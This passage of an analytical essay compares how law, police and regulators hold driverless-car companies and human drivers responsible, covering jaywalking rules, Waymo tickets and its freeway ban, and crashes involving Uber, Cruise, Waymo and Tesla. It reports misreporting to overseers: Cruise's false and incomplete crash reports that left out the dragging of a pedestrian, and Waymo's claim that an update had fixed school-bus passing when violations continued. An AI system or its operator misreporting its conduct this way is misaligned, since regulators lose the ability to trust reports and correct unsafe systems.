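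The industry then set out to change whom the public blamed. "Jay" was slang for a country person who didn't know how to behave in a city, and motoring clubs spread the word "jaywalker" to make walking in the road look foolish. In some cities, Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they had crossed in the wrong place. A trade association wrote free articles for newspapers from crash details that reporters sent in, and the articles usually blamed the pedestrian. Los Angeles adopted strict pedestrian rules in 1925. A national model ordinance followed in 1928, and many cities copied it.

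Norton's history shows that the pedestrian's fault is partly a policy choice. Legislators put the risk on walkers because human drivers at speed could not reliably see them and stop. This does not prove that the rule is bad, since fast traffic makes crossing in the middle of a block more dangerous, and people are safer when walkers and drivers know where to expect each other.

Police have enforced jaywalking laws very unevenly. *Walking While Black* (2017), by ProPublica and the Florida Times-Union, examined five years of pedestrian tickets in Jacksonville, Florida. Black residents made up 29 per cent of the population but received 55 per cent of the tickets, and were almost three times as likely as white residents to get one. The sheriff's office defended the tickets as a safety measure, but the reporters found no strong link between where officers wrote them and where pedestrians died.

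In New York City, more than 90 per cent of the people ticketed for jaywalking in 2023 were Black or Latino. Those groups make up about half of the city, so they were at least nine times as likely as other residents to receive a ticket. Population is an imperfect benchmark, because some people walk more than others or live beside wide roads with few crosswalks. These differences might explain part of the Jacksonville figure, but they can hardly explain New York's, since people of every background jaywalk there daily.

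California and New York City have largely stopped punishing jaywalking. Since January 2023, California police may stop a jaywalker only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. New York's city council legalised jaywalking in 2024, and the change took effect early the next year. Roughly 1,100 pedestrians a year died in California both shortly before and after its repeal. That is weak evidence that the change was safe, because vehicle speeds, drinking and the amount people walk also affect the total. The repeal may also have changed people's behaviour little if few had expected a ticket before it. California's legislature has asked the Highway Patrol to report on the law's effects by 2028.

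### What a jaywalking finding does for the driver

After both repeals, drivers and their insurers can still argue that a pedestrian caused her own injury, even though the police could not have fined her for crossing. A Californian who crosses mid-block must still take care and yield to nearby traffic, and New York's law gives no right of way to people outside a crosswalk.

The argument helps the driver in both criminal and civil cases. A prosecutor who thinks the victim stepped out unexpectedly will usually doubt that a jury would find the driver criminally careless, and some offences, such as the Texas crosswalk felony, protect only people who were crossing lawfully. In a civil claim, a finding that the victim was partly at fault reduces the award or, in some states, ends the claim.

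In one Georgia case, prosecutors went further and charged the pedestrian, Raquel Nelson. In April 2010, she got off a bus near Atlanta with her three children. Her home was across a five-lane road, and the nearest crosswalk was about a third of a mile away. Her four-year-old son ran into the road, and a driver, Jerry Guy, hit and killed him and left the scene. Guy was blind in one eye, had two earlier hit-and-run convictions, and admitted that he had drunk some alcohol and taken painkillers. He pleaded guilty to hit-and-run and served six months.

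A jury convicted Nelson of vehicular homicide, although she had not been driving, and she faced up to three years in prison. After a public outcry, the judge offered her a year's probation or a new trial, and she chose the trial. Prosecutors dropped the homicide charge in 2013, and she paid a $200 fine for jaywalking. Her case is extreme and is little evidence of how often such prosecutions happen, but the road design that put her at risk is ordinary. People without cars are the most likely to live near bus stops like hers, so they are the most likely to face the jaywalking defence after a crash.

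Courts have long limited that defence. In *Davies v Mann*, an English case of 1842, a man left his donkey in the road with its front feet tied, and a fast-moving wagon ran it over. The owner could recover despite his carelessness because the wagon's driver could have avoided the animal. This became the doctrine of "last clear chance", under which a careless victim can collect in full if the other side had the last opportunity to prevent the harm. It still matters in the few states where any fault by the victim would otherwise end the claim. Elsewhere, jurors mostly consider the same facts when they divide the blame.

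### When the car can see and stop

Driverless cars will often have that last chance when a human driver would not. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 80 feet ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet a second. Assume a person takes 1.5 seconds to react, software takes 0.3 seconds, and either car then needs 43 feet to brake.

| Who is driving | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Result at 80 feet |
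|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive person | 66 feet | 109 feet | Hits her at about 25 miles an hour |
| Software | 13 feet | 56 feet | Stops 24 feet short |

The pedestrian does the same thing in both cases. A jury could reasonably put most or all of the blame on her if a human driver hits her. But if a driverless car hits her, something in the car has failed, because it had room to stop.

Koopman and Widen's "computer driver" proposal, under which software is held to the care expected of a human driver, would seem to let the maker escape negligence liability here, because no careful human could have stopped in time. The same reasoning would protect a maker whose designers never planned for people outside crosswalks. Elaine Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe when the Uber test car killed her, and federal investigators found that the car's software made no allowance for jaywalkers.

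The best reason to keep the defence is Talley's worry that pedestrians will deliberately step in front of cautious driverless cars. Neither a human driver nor software could stop for someone who jumps out ten feet in front of a moving car, so it would be unfair to hold the maker liable for that injury as though its software had made a mistake.

A sensible rule would let makers of driverless cars argue that a jaywalker was partly at fault, but they would need to show more than that she crossed outside the crosswalk, which is often almost enough when drivers use this defence. Courts should judge the maker's share of the fault by what a well-designed system could have done from the moment the pedestrian became visible. The same percentage rule should apply to people and companies, so a pedestrian who is 30 per cent at fault would lose 30 per cent of her award from either. But her percentage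 would often be lower in a case against a company, because courts compare both sides' conduct and the software had more time to act than a driver would.

One objection is that this rule punishes a company for fitting good sensors, since a company whose cars detect less has more excuses. Courts can avoid that by asking what systems in common use could have detected, so that using poor sensors counts as part of the fault. The rule should also cost a company like Waymo little, because its cars rarely injure pedestrians.

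### A ticket without a driver

Police have had the opposite problem with driverless cars, because a ticket for a moving violation has to go to a driver. San Francisco's then police chief, Bill Scott, instructed officers that "no citation for a moving violation can be issued" to a car in driverless mode, according to NBC Bay Area's *Driverless cars immune from traffic tickets in California under current laws*. In 2025, San Bruno officers looking for drunk drivers stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. They wrote on social media that their citation books had no box for "robot", Har (2025) reported in *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*.

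The notice of AV noncompliance, available since July 2026, is California's replacement for a ticket. Phil Ting, the legislator who wrote the state's jaywalking repeal, also wrote the 2024 law that created it. The Miami Herald explains the reason for sending it to the manufacturer, which is that the cars run on integrated hardware and software that the manufacturer is responsible for correcting. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out most of the procedure:

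1. A police officer sees an alleged traffic violation. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. The officer leaves the notice where the car keeps its registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to an address the company has filed.
3. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer thought the driving endangered others and marked the notice for priority review, the company has 24 hours.
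4. The DMV may ask for video of the stop and for data on the car's speed, braking, steering and distance from anything in its path.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a staff briefing for a June hearing, says that a notice carries no specified penalty and that it is unclear what action the DMV may take in response. The rules are clearer about late reporting than about the traffic violation itself, since a company that misses the deadline for forwarding a notice can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

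A company might also find it easy to hide a notice from the DMV. According to the Assembly briefing, police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and they have no obvious way to check that the company forwarded its own. The company's deadline starts when it receives the notice, but nobody may be in the car when the officer leaves it there. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a Waymo driving around San Francisco with a parking ticket on its windshield. Police could fix this simply by sending every notice to the DMV and the company at the same time.

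Neither the DMV nor the police appear to have published a count of the notices issued. Without one, the public cannot tell whether officers use the notices, whether one company receives more than another, or whether the rate falls after a software update.

A human driver who breaks the same rule faces a fine and usually a "point" on his record. California can suspend the licence of anyone who collects four points in a year. The lack of a fine matters less than the lack of points, since a few hundred dollars would hardly influence a large company. Video and braking data, which no officer gets from an ordinary motorist, could do more than a fine to prevent the next violation. But under the points system a driver knows in advance how many violations will put his licence at risk, and AI makers have no equivalent.

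Some failures also don't suit a notice for each car. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the Assembly briefing. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Hundreds of notices would have poorly described a single weakness in how the software and the company's support staff handled dark traffic signals. The state instead made companies staff an emergency line that answers within 30 seconds.

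### Paying for the same mistake 577 times

A parking ticket goes to the vehicle's owner, so a driverless car can get one like any other car. San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines of $957,008, according to city data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). In all of 2024, the city issued the company 589.

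Much of the increase comes from the growth of the fleet. The company had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area in August 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. For a fleet of 1,200, the 4,131 tickets from the first half of 2026 average about one per car every two months, and the fines average roughly $2 per car per day. The true averages are somewhat higher, because the fleet was smaller for part of that time and some cars operate outside the city.

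The locations of the tickets are harder to explain by growth. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars received 577 tickets at a single address near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at another address and 288 on one stretch of a downtown street. Those three places account for about 15 per cent of the total. The most common violation, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in spaces reserved for buses and other specific vehicles. Austin has far fewer tickets but a similar pattern, according to the headline of Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026).

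A person who got a ticket every time he stopped at one address would probably stop somewhere else, but Waymo may have decided to keep stopping in such places. It told The Washington Times (2025) that most of its parking violations follow a drop-off, when the car stops in a restricted zone because the alternative is a busy road or a place too far away. That can be a reasonable choice for one passenger, but blocking a bus lane also harms people outside the car. The company has little financial reason to consider them if a ticket costs about $115 and most stops go unpunished.

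Koopman told Electrek that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo". Waymo replied that it pays "like any other driver" and is working with the city on the problem. But it pays more like a delivery company. New York City has for years let large delivery fleets settle their parking tickets at set rates if they give up the right to contest them, which makes the fine a routine cost of doing business. Treating Waymo like human-driven fleets would therefore not solve the problem. A fine that rose with each ticket at the same address would better suit a company that can change how all its cars behave at once, and a city could apply it to delivery vans too.

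### The freeway order

The DMV's power over permits is much more serious for a company than any ticket. On November 11, 2026, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, and the public learned of the order six days later. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its permit for driverless testing.

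Two incidents prompted the order. On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Within days, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and video showed an officer swerving in front of it. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt at the construction site and the cars hit nothing.

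The DMV was reacting to the failure of Waymo's earlier fix as much as to the new incidents. After its cars entered construction zones in May, Waymo paused freeway rides. Its June recall described more than a dozen such entries, and it resumed freeway service later in the year. A DMV spokesman said in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" and put construction workers at risk.

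To regain access to California freeways, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV gave no timetable. Waymo has also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Its cars still use ordinary streets, and it still tests on freeways with a person at the wheel. By early December, neither Waymo nor the DMV appeared to have announced an end to the restriction.

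Before April 2026, the DMV could not have made this order because it could only suspend or revoke a permit. By the Assembly's count, it had done so to just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. When Cruise's cars kept blocking traffic in 2023, the department had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. Now that it can impose milder restrictions, the department will probably act sooner and more often.

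The nearest human equivalent to the Waymo order is a restricted licence. California can bar a person from driving on freeways but not on other roads, typically because of poor eyesight or another medical condition. The order imposes the same limit on a whole fleet.

Whether the freeway ban is harsher than the treatment of human drivers depends on whether the fleet or each car counts as the driver. If the fleet is one driver and got a point for each of the four cars in the November incidents, it reached four points in about a week. A person with that record could lose their licence completely, so a ban limited to freeways looks lenient. If each car is a driver, four of more than 1,200 have one point each, and none would be close to a suspension.

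Neither way of counting adjusts for distance. Waymo's cars covered 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, or about 22 million a year. About 1,700 people driving 13,000 miles a year each would cover the same distance, and they would also collect some points. A fair comparison would measure how often cars enter closed lanes per million freeway miles, but nobody seems to record that figure for human drivers. Waymo cites its low crash rate in its defence, but its human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the rate can't show that passengers are safer there with its software than with a human driver.

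The order is still easier to justify than a suspension based on points alone. The same software runs in every car, and the company's first fix had not worked, so every car in the fleet was a risk to the next construction crew. Enforcement is also more certain, because Waymo can keep all its cars off the freeway with one software change, while many people keep driving after losing their licences.

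Even so, many drivers convicted after killing a pedestrian keep their licences, while Waymo lost access to every freeway in the state after incidents in which nobody was hurt. This contrast is a good argument for restricting dangerous human drivers more often, but a poor one for letting driverless cars back into construction zones, because restrictions are meant to prevent injuries and the DMV had evidence that one was likely.

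### Do tickets teach people more than fleets?

Austin's school district has argued that Waymo's software, unlike human drivers, does not learn from tickets. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and cameras on the district's buses record those who don't. Between the start of the school year and late November 2025, the cameras caught Waymo's cars passing stopped buses 19 times. An official in the district's police department said that 98 per cent of people who receive one ticket for this never receive another.

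The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were running, and the company refused. In December, Waymo announced a recall to change the software, two weeks after claiming that an update had already fixed the problem, according to SlashGear's *Are Waymo Robotaxis Putting School Children At Risk?*. The district had counted at least five more violations after Waymo said it had updated the cars.

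NHTSA had already opened an inquiry after a Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. The car set off again too early, so its error was in how long it waited, not simply in overlooking the bus. A human driver who had read the traffic code would know how long to wait, and a correct update would supply that rule to every car.

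The 98 per cent figure does little to show that drivers learn from tickets. Suppose a driver meets 20 stopped school buses a year and illegally passes one in every thousand. After a ticket, he has a 98 per cent chance of getting through the next year without another, even if the ticket taught him nothing. Suppose a fleet of 200 cars makes the same mistake at the same rate, and each car also meets 20 buses a year. The fleet meets 4,000 buses and illegally passes about four of them. It would look like a repeat offender, although its error rate per bus is the same as the driver's.

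A better test would compare violations per stopped bus before and after the ticket for people, and before and after the update for software, but the district's figures don't allow that. The violations that followed the first update do show that it failed to fix the problem, so a fleet doesn't automatically learn from each error. A company can correct every car overnight only after its engineers have found the right correction. The construction-zone incidents followed the same sequence of a fault, a recall and a recurrence.

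People can also be slow to learn from tickets. The advocacy site Streetsblog has followed several of Waymo's cars in New York, where the company's permits to test its software expired on April 1, 2026, and employees took over the driving. Streetsblog NYC's *Tuesday's Headlines* (2026) found no reckless driving by the software, but one car then got nine speed-camera tickets in about five weeks with employees driving. Several employees may have shared that car, and some tickets may not have arrived before the next offence. In New York, a camera ticket goes to the vehicle's owner, costs $50 and adds no points to anyone's licence, so whoever was speeding may never have had to pay.

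## Crashes where a person and a machine both faced blame

In a few crashes, a person and a driving system both contributed to an injury, or investigators had reason to ask whether both did. Because the victim, the road and the local law are the same for both, these crashes allow a closer comparison than general statistics about fleets and drivers. The consequences if only people had been driving still have to be estimated from how prosecutors and insurers usually treat such crashes.

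### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe when an Uber test car driven by software hit her at 39 miles an hour. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency looks for causes and does not assign legal fault.

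| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision, then held back the brakes for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
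| 0.02 | No further action | Turned the steering wheel |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier movements, but it discarded Herzberg's earlier movements each time it reclassified her. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would stay there. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way, until she was almost in front of the car.

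The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could predict that someone would cross mid-block only after it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber had also limited the car's braking. The one-second delay was meant to prevent sudden stops for false alarms, and if hard braking could no longer avoid a crash, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but that system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations suggest that an ordinary safety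 feature might have saved her, though Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

Vasquez could probably have saved her too. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The car was still 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have stopped in about 195 feet. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause.

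Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone.

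Uber faced no criminal charge. Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* explained that Yavapai County decided the case because Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had a potential conflict of interest. Yavapai County's prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability", Fortune (2019) reported. Uber settled with Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms 11 days after her death, according to Vanian (2018), in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*. Arizona's governor barred the company from testing in the state.

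That outcome is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's findings about Uber. The agency listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing causes. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee. Arizona law allows prosecutors to charge a company with negligent homicide. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury heard the evidence about Uber's role. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in Vasquez's position, who takes the blame for a system that she only partly controls.

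If Vasquez had been driving an ordinary car, she would probably not have faced a homicide charge. She was apparently sober and stayed at the scene, and Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk at night with methamphetamine in her blood. Streetsblog (2020) called the charge perhaps the most unusual thing about the death. But a camera inside the car had filmed Vasquez's eyes throughout the trip, and police obtained records from the streaming services. Few prosecutors have such evidence against a distracted motorist, and this may explain the charge better than the car's software does.

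The result for Uber was much the same as for a delivery company whose driver kills someone, but Uber was more responsible than such a company would be. It designed the car's perception software and set its emergency brakes to switch off, and a delivery company does neither with its vans.

### San Francisco, 2023

In the Cruise case, the human driver who caused the first collision disappeared. On October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing Market Street in San Francisco against the light when a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her, then stopped. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024) reported that the robotaxi's software had wrongly identified the impact as a side collision. The car therefore tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles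 an hour.

The Nissan's driver, whom police considered the most at fault, fled. Police were still investigating in May 2024, and no arrest appears to have been announced since. In California, leaving the scene of a crash that kills or permanently injures someone can bring up to four years in prison, so the driver had a strong reason to avoid being found. The woman also lost the chance to claim on the driver's insurance, though it might not have helped her much, because California then required only $15,000 of cover for each injured person.

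Cruise paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, according to *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian* (Mathews, 2024). The figure came from an unnamed source, and Fortune says it verified the figure independently. Even $8 million is more than 500 times the insurance that the Nissan's driver had to carry.

Cruise may have had to pay more because the other driver was missing. Under California law, a defendant who is partly to blame for an injury can owe all of the victim's medical costs and lost earnings, even if someone else was more to blame. Only losses such as pain and suffering are divided according to fault. A human driver in the robotaxi's place would have faced the same rule, but few drivers could have paid much.

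The rest of Cruise's penalties had less to do with the injury than with what the company told officials.

| Consequence for Cruise | Size | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the woman | $8 million to $12 million, reportedly | The injury |
| Software recall | 950 cars | Unsafe driving after a crash |
| Suspension of its driverless permit | All driverless service in California | Unsafe driving and misleading the DMV |
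| NHTSA fine | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000, with prosecution deferred for three years | A false crash report |
| Settlement proposed to California's utilities commission | $112,500 | Omitting facts |

Cruise's three penalties for misleading officials total about $2.1 million, but no agency fined it for dragging the woman. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* covers NHTSA's fine. Fortune (2024) reported that the utilities commission could also have fined Cruise up to $1.5 million, and that Cruise first offered $75,000.

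Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Cruise's staff planned to play a video of the whole crash in those briefings and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it properly in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

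The law firm concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The criminal case reflects worse on Cruise, which accepted responsibility in its agreement with prosecutors for giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA received the full video the day after the crash, but Cruise's written report that afternoon left out the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the crash.

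The permit suspension is the hardest penalty to assign because nobody can separate the DMV's two reasons for it after the fact. The DMV said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the crash and suspended the permit 11 days after receiving the full video. If Cruise had been frank, it might still have lost its permit, since a car that drags an injured person has a serious fault, but it might also have kept the permit by recalling the cars quickly.

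The suspension contributed to losses far larger than the fines. GM cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion and replaced most of its managers, and in December 2024 it stopped funding the robotaxi business. Individual drivers rarely face similar consequences. KQED found that nearly 40 per cent of the Californians charged with vehicular manslaughter since 2019 have a valid licence.

If a person had been driving the second car, investigators would have asked whether he felt something under the wheels. If he had stopped, stayed and told the police what had happened, he would probably have faced an insurance claim and perhaps no penalty, but if he had hidden the dragging, he would have risked prosecution, as Cruise did. The fairest human comparison for Cruise's false report is therefore the conduct of the Nissan's driver, who also tried to avoid responsibility. That driver could face prison, but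 the authorities caught only Cruise, which had a permit, an office and a duty to report.

### Dallas, 2026

A similar crash in Dallas, late on a Friday night in August 2026, ended very differently. A man stepped into the street outside a crosswalk and an SUV hit him from behind, throwing him about 30 feet into the side of an empty Waymo coming the other way. He died in hospital.

Waymo said its car was travelling at about 24 miles an hour when it detected the man roughly 150 feet ahead, on the far side of the road. The car began to slow in case he crossed into its lane, and was moving at about 5 miles an hour when he struck its left rear side. It then stopped. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) gives these figures and reports that police said nobody was at fault. The SUV's driver also stopped and cooperated with police, according to Fox 4's *Pedestrian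 struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*.

The police were generous to the SUV's driver, who was reportedly going about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. A car at 35 mph carries about a third more energy than at 30, and its driver has less time to brake. The police finding does not bind a civil court. If the man's family sued and showed that the speeding contributed to his death, the driver could owe them damages, reduced by the man's share of the fault. A claim against Waymo would be much weaker, because its car had nearly stopped and the man hit it near the back.

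The police would very likely have reached the same conclusion if people had been driving both vehicles. This is the clearest example of equal treatment among these cases, and that treatment probably depended on facts that strongly favoured the company. Templeton, whom Alvarez cites, contrasts Waymo's openness with Cruise's conduct, but Waymo's facts were easier to disclose because its car, unlike Cruise's, did not drag anyone.

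### Santa Monica, 2026

In Santa Monica, Waymo went further and argued that its car had done better than a human driver would have. On January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a school drop-off queue, ran between two stopped vehicles and crossed in front of a Waymo, which hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb and did not need an ambulance.

Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the student, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) confirms the approach speed but gives no speed at impact, so Waymo is so far the only source for the figure of under 6.

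Arithmetic supports the claim about reactions. Under hard braking, a car needs about 12 feet to slow from 17 miles an hour to 6, and about 4.5 feet to slow from 17 to 14. The difference is 7.5 feet, which a car at 17 miles an hour covers in 0.3 seconds. Waymo's model therefore implies that an attentive person would have started to brake only 0.3 seconds after the software did. That is generous to the person, who would have hit the girl before braking at all if he had reacted a full second later than the software.

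The human driver would also have reached her about 0.2 seconds sooner. She would have run a couple of feet less by then but would still have been in front of the car, so a slower reaction would not have let her escape.

But the claim assumes that the person would also have approached at 17 miles an hour. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and 17² minus 6² is 253, or roughly 15.9². So the braking that slowed the Waymo from 17 to 6 would have stopped it completely from about 15.9 miles an hour or less. With the same reactions, the software would have stopped in time at 15.

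The speed limit rose from 15 to 25 miles an hour about 40 feet before the point where the car hit her, and the car could have reached 17 legally by speeding up gently from there. Even so, a cautious driver might have stayed at or below 15 while passing a line of cars dropping children at a school. A person with the reactions in Waymo's model would have had to approach at about 12 miles an hour or less to stop in time.

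If the software was at fault, it was therefore for its speed, not its reactions. NHTSA is investigating this in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), an inquiry into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

A human driver who caused such minor injuries would almost certainly not have faced a criminal charge, but might have faced a small insurance claim. The girl's conduct would have reduced that claim less than an adult's would, since courts expect less care from children. Waymo faces two federal investigations, and NHTSA's covers an estimated 3,067 cars. No federal agency would normally investigate a crash like this between a human driver and a child who walked away. An investigation is not a punishment, though, and the larger scale is reasonable because cars running the same software will pass thousands of other schools.

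### When a driver was supposed to be watching

Blame is divided differently when a car has driver assistance, because the person behind the wheel is still the legal driver. Kevin Riad was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when it killed two people in Gardena, California, in December 2019. When prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, NHTSA said that "every vehicle requires the human driver to be in control at all times" (Fortune, 2022). Riad pleaded no contest in 2023. He faced more than seven years in prison, but the judge gave him two years of probation, and a court later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution. The victims' families sued both Riad and Tesla.

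Riad's sentence was lenient for two deaths, though many other convicted drivers also spend little or no time in jail. He was charged even though he was using Autopilot, and his use of it did not clearly make his sentence harsher. He and Vasquez had each relied on software they were supposed to supervise, and both were sentenced to probation.

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His Tesla went through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode part of the system. Tesla argued that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot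 and let people use it on roads it was not designed for.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami valued the losses at $129 million and put 67 per cent of the blame on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. Florida makes each defendant pay only for its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation. McGee, who had already settled, would have owed about $86 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the company's total to about $243 million.

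The compensation was consistent with treating the person and the company alike, since each was responsible for a share of the same loss. But the punitive damages treated Tesla more harshly, raising its total to almost three times McGee's notional share even though the jury had found him twice as much at fault. A similar crash involving only people would hardly ever lead to such a sum, because most drivers could not pay it and a moment's distraction rarely justifies punitive damages.

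Deterrence theory would support the extra $200 million if Tesla had a good chance of escaping liability. The plaintiffs' lawyers said that Tesla had hidden or lost data from the moments before the crash, which an expert they hired then recovered. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. If a company can make crash data hard to obtain, some victims will never prove their claims. Nobody calculated how often such claims fail, so it is unclear whether $200 million was the right correction.

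Before the trial, Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. It asked the judge to throw out the verdict, and the judge refused in February 2026. Tesla has said it will appeal, so the final payment could still be lower.

Tesla avoided a verdict in another case by settling in June 2026, as Chen reported. The lawsuit concerned the death of Johna Story, 71, in Arizona in November 2023. She had stopped to help direct traffic around an earlier crash when a Tesla hit her in strong sun glare. The car was using Full Self-Driving, which requires a person to supervise it. NHTSA has been investigating how the system performs in poor visibility since October 2024, and the inquiry includes her death. After losing in Miami, Tesla had an obvious reason to avoid another jury trial over a pedestrian's death, though companies also settle for many other reasons.

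If a motorist without driver assistance had hit Story in the same glare, her family would mainly have had a claim against that driver's insurance. The driver might have avoided prosecution because of the glare, but a court could still have found him negligent for not slowing down when he couldn't see.

### Who paid and who was prosecuted

| Crash | What the person faced | What the company faced | Likely result if only people had been driving |
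|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Homicide charge, endangerment plea, three years' probation | Private settlement, ban on testing in Arizona, no charge | Probably no homicide charge, insurance payment |
| San Francisco, 2023 | No known arrest of the hit-and-run driver | $8–12 million settlement, permit suspension, recall, about $2.1 million in fines and proposed penalties | Same for the first driver, small insurance payment from the second |
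| Dallas, 2026 | Police found no fault | Police found no fault | Same |
| Santa Monica, 2026 | No human driver | Two federal investigations | No charge, small insurance claim |
| Gardena, 2019 | Manslaughter conviction, two years' probation, $23,000 restitution | Lawsuits | Possible manslaughter charge |
| Key Largo, 2019 | 67 per cent of the fault, private settlement | 33 per cent of the fault, $243 million verdict | Insurance payment, no large punitive award |
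| Arizona, 2023 | Unknown | Private settlement, federal inquiry | Insurance payment |

Everyone convicted of a crime over the deaths was supposed to be supervising software, and companies paid the large sums. This split follows from the law as much as from any attitude to machines, since a supervising driver is easy to charge and a company is worth suing. Cruise was the only company to face a criminal case, which was over a false report.

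These cases are not a representative sample. Several became famous because they were the first of their kind, and Cruise's became famous because of what the company concealed. In 2023, Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot crashes, but those wins received much less attention than its loss in Miami.

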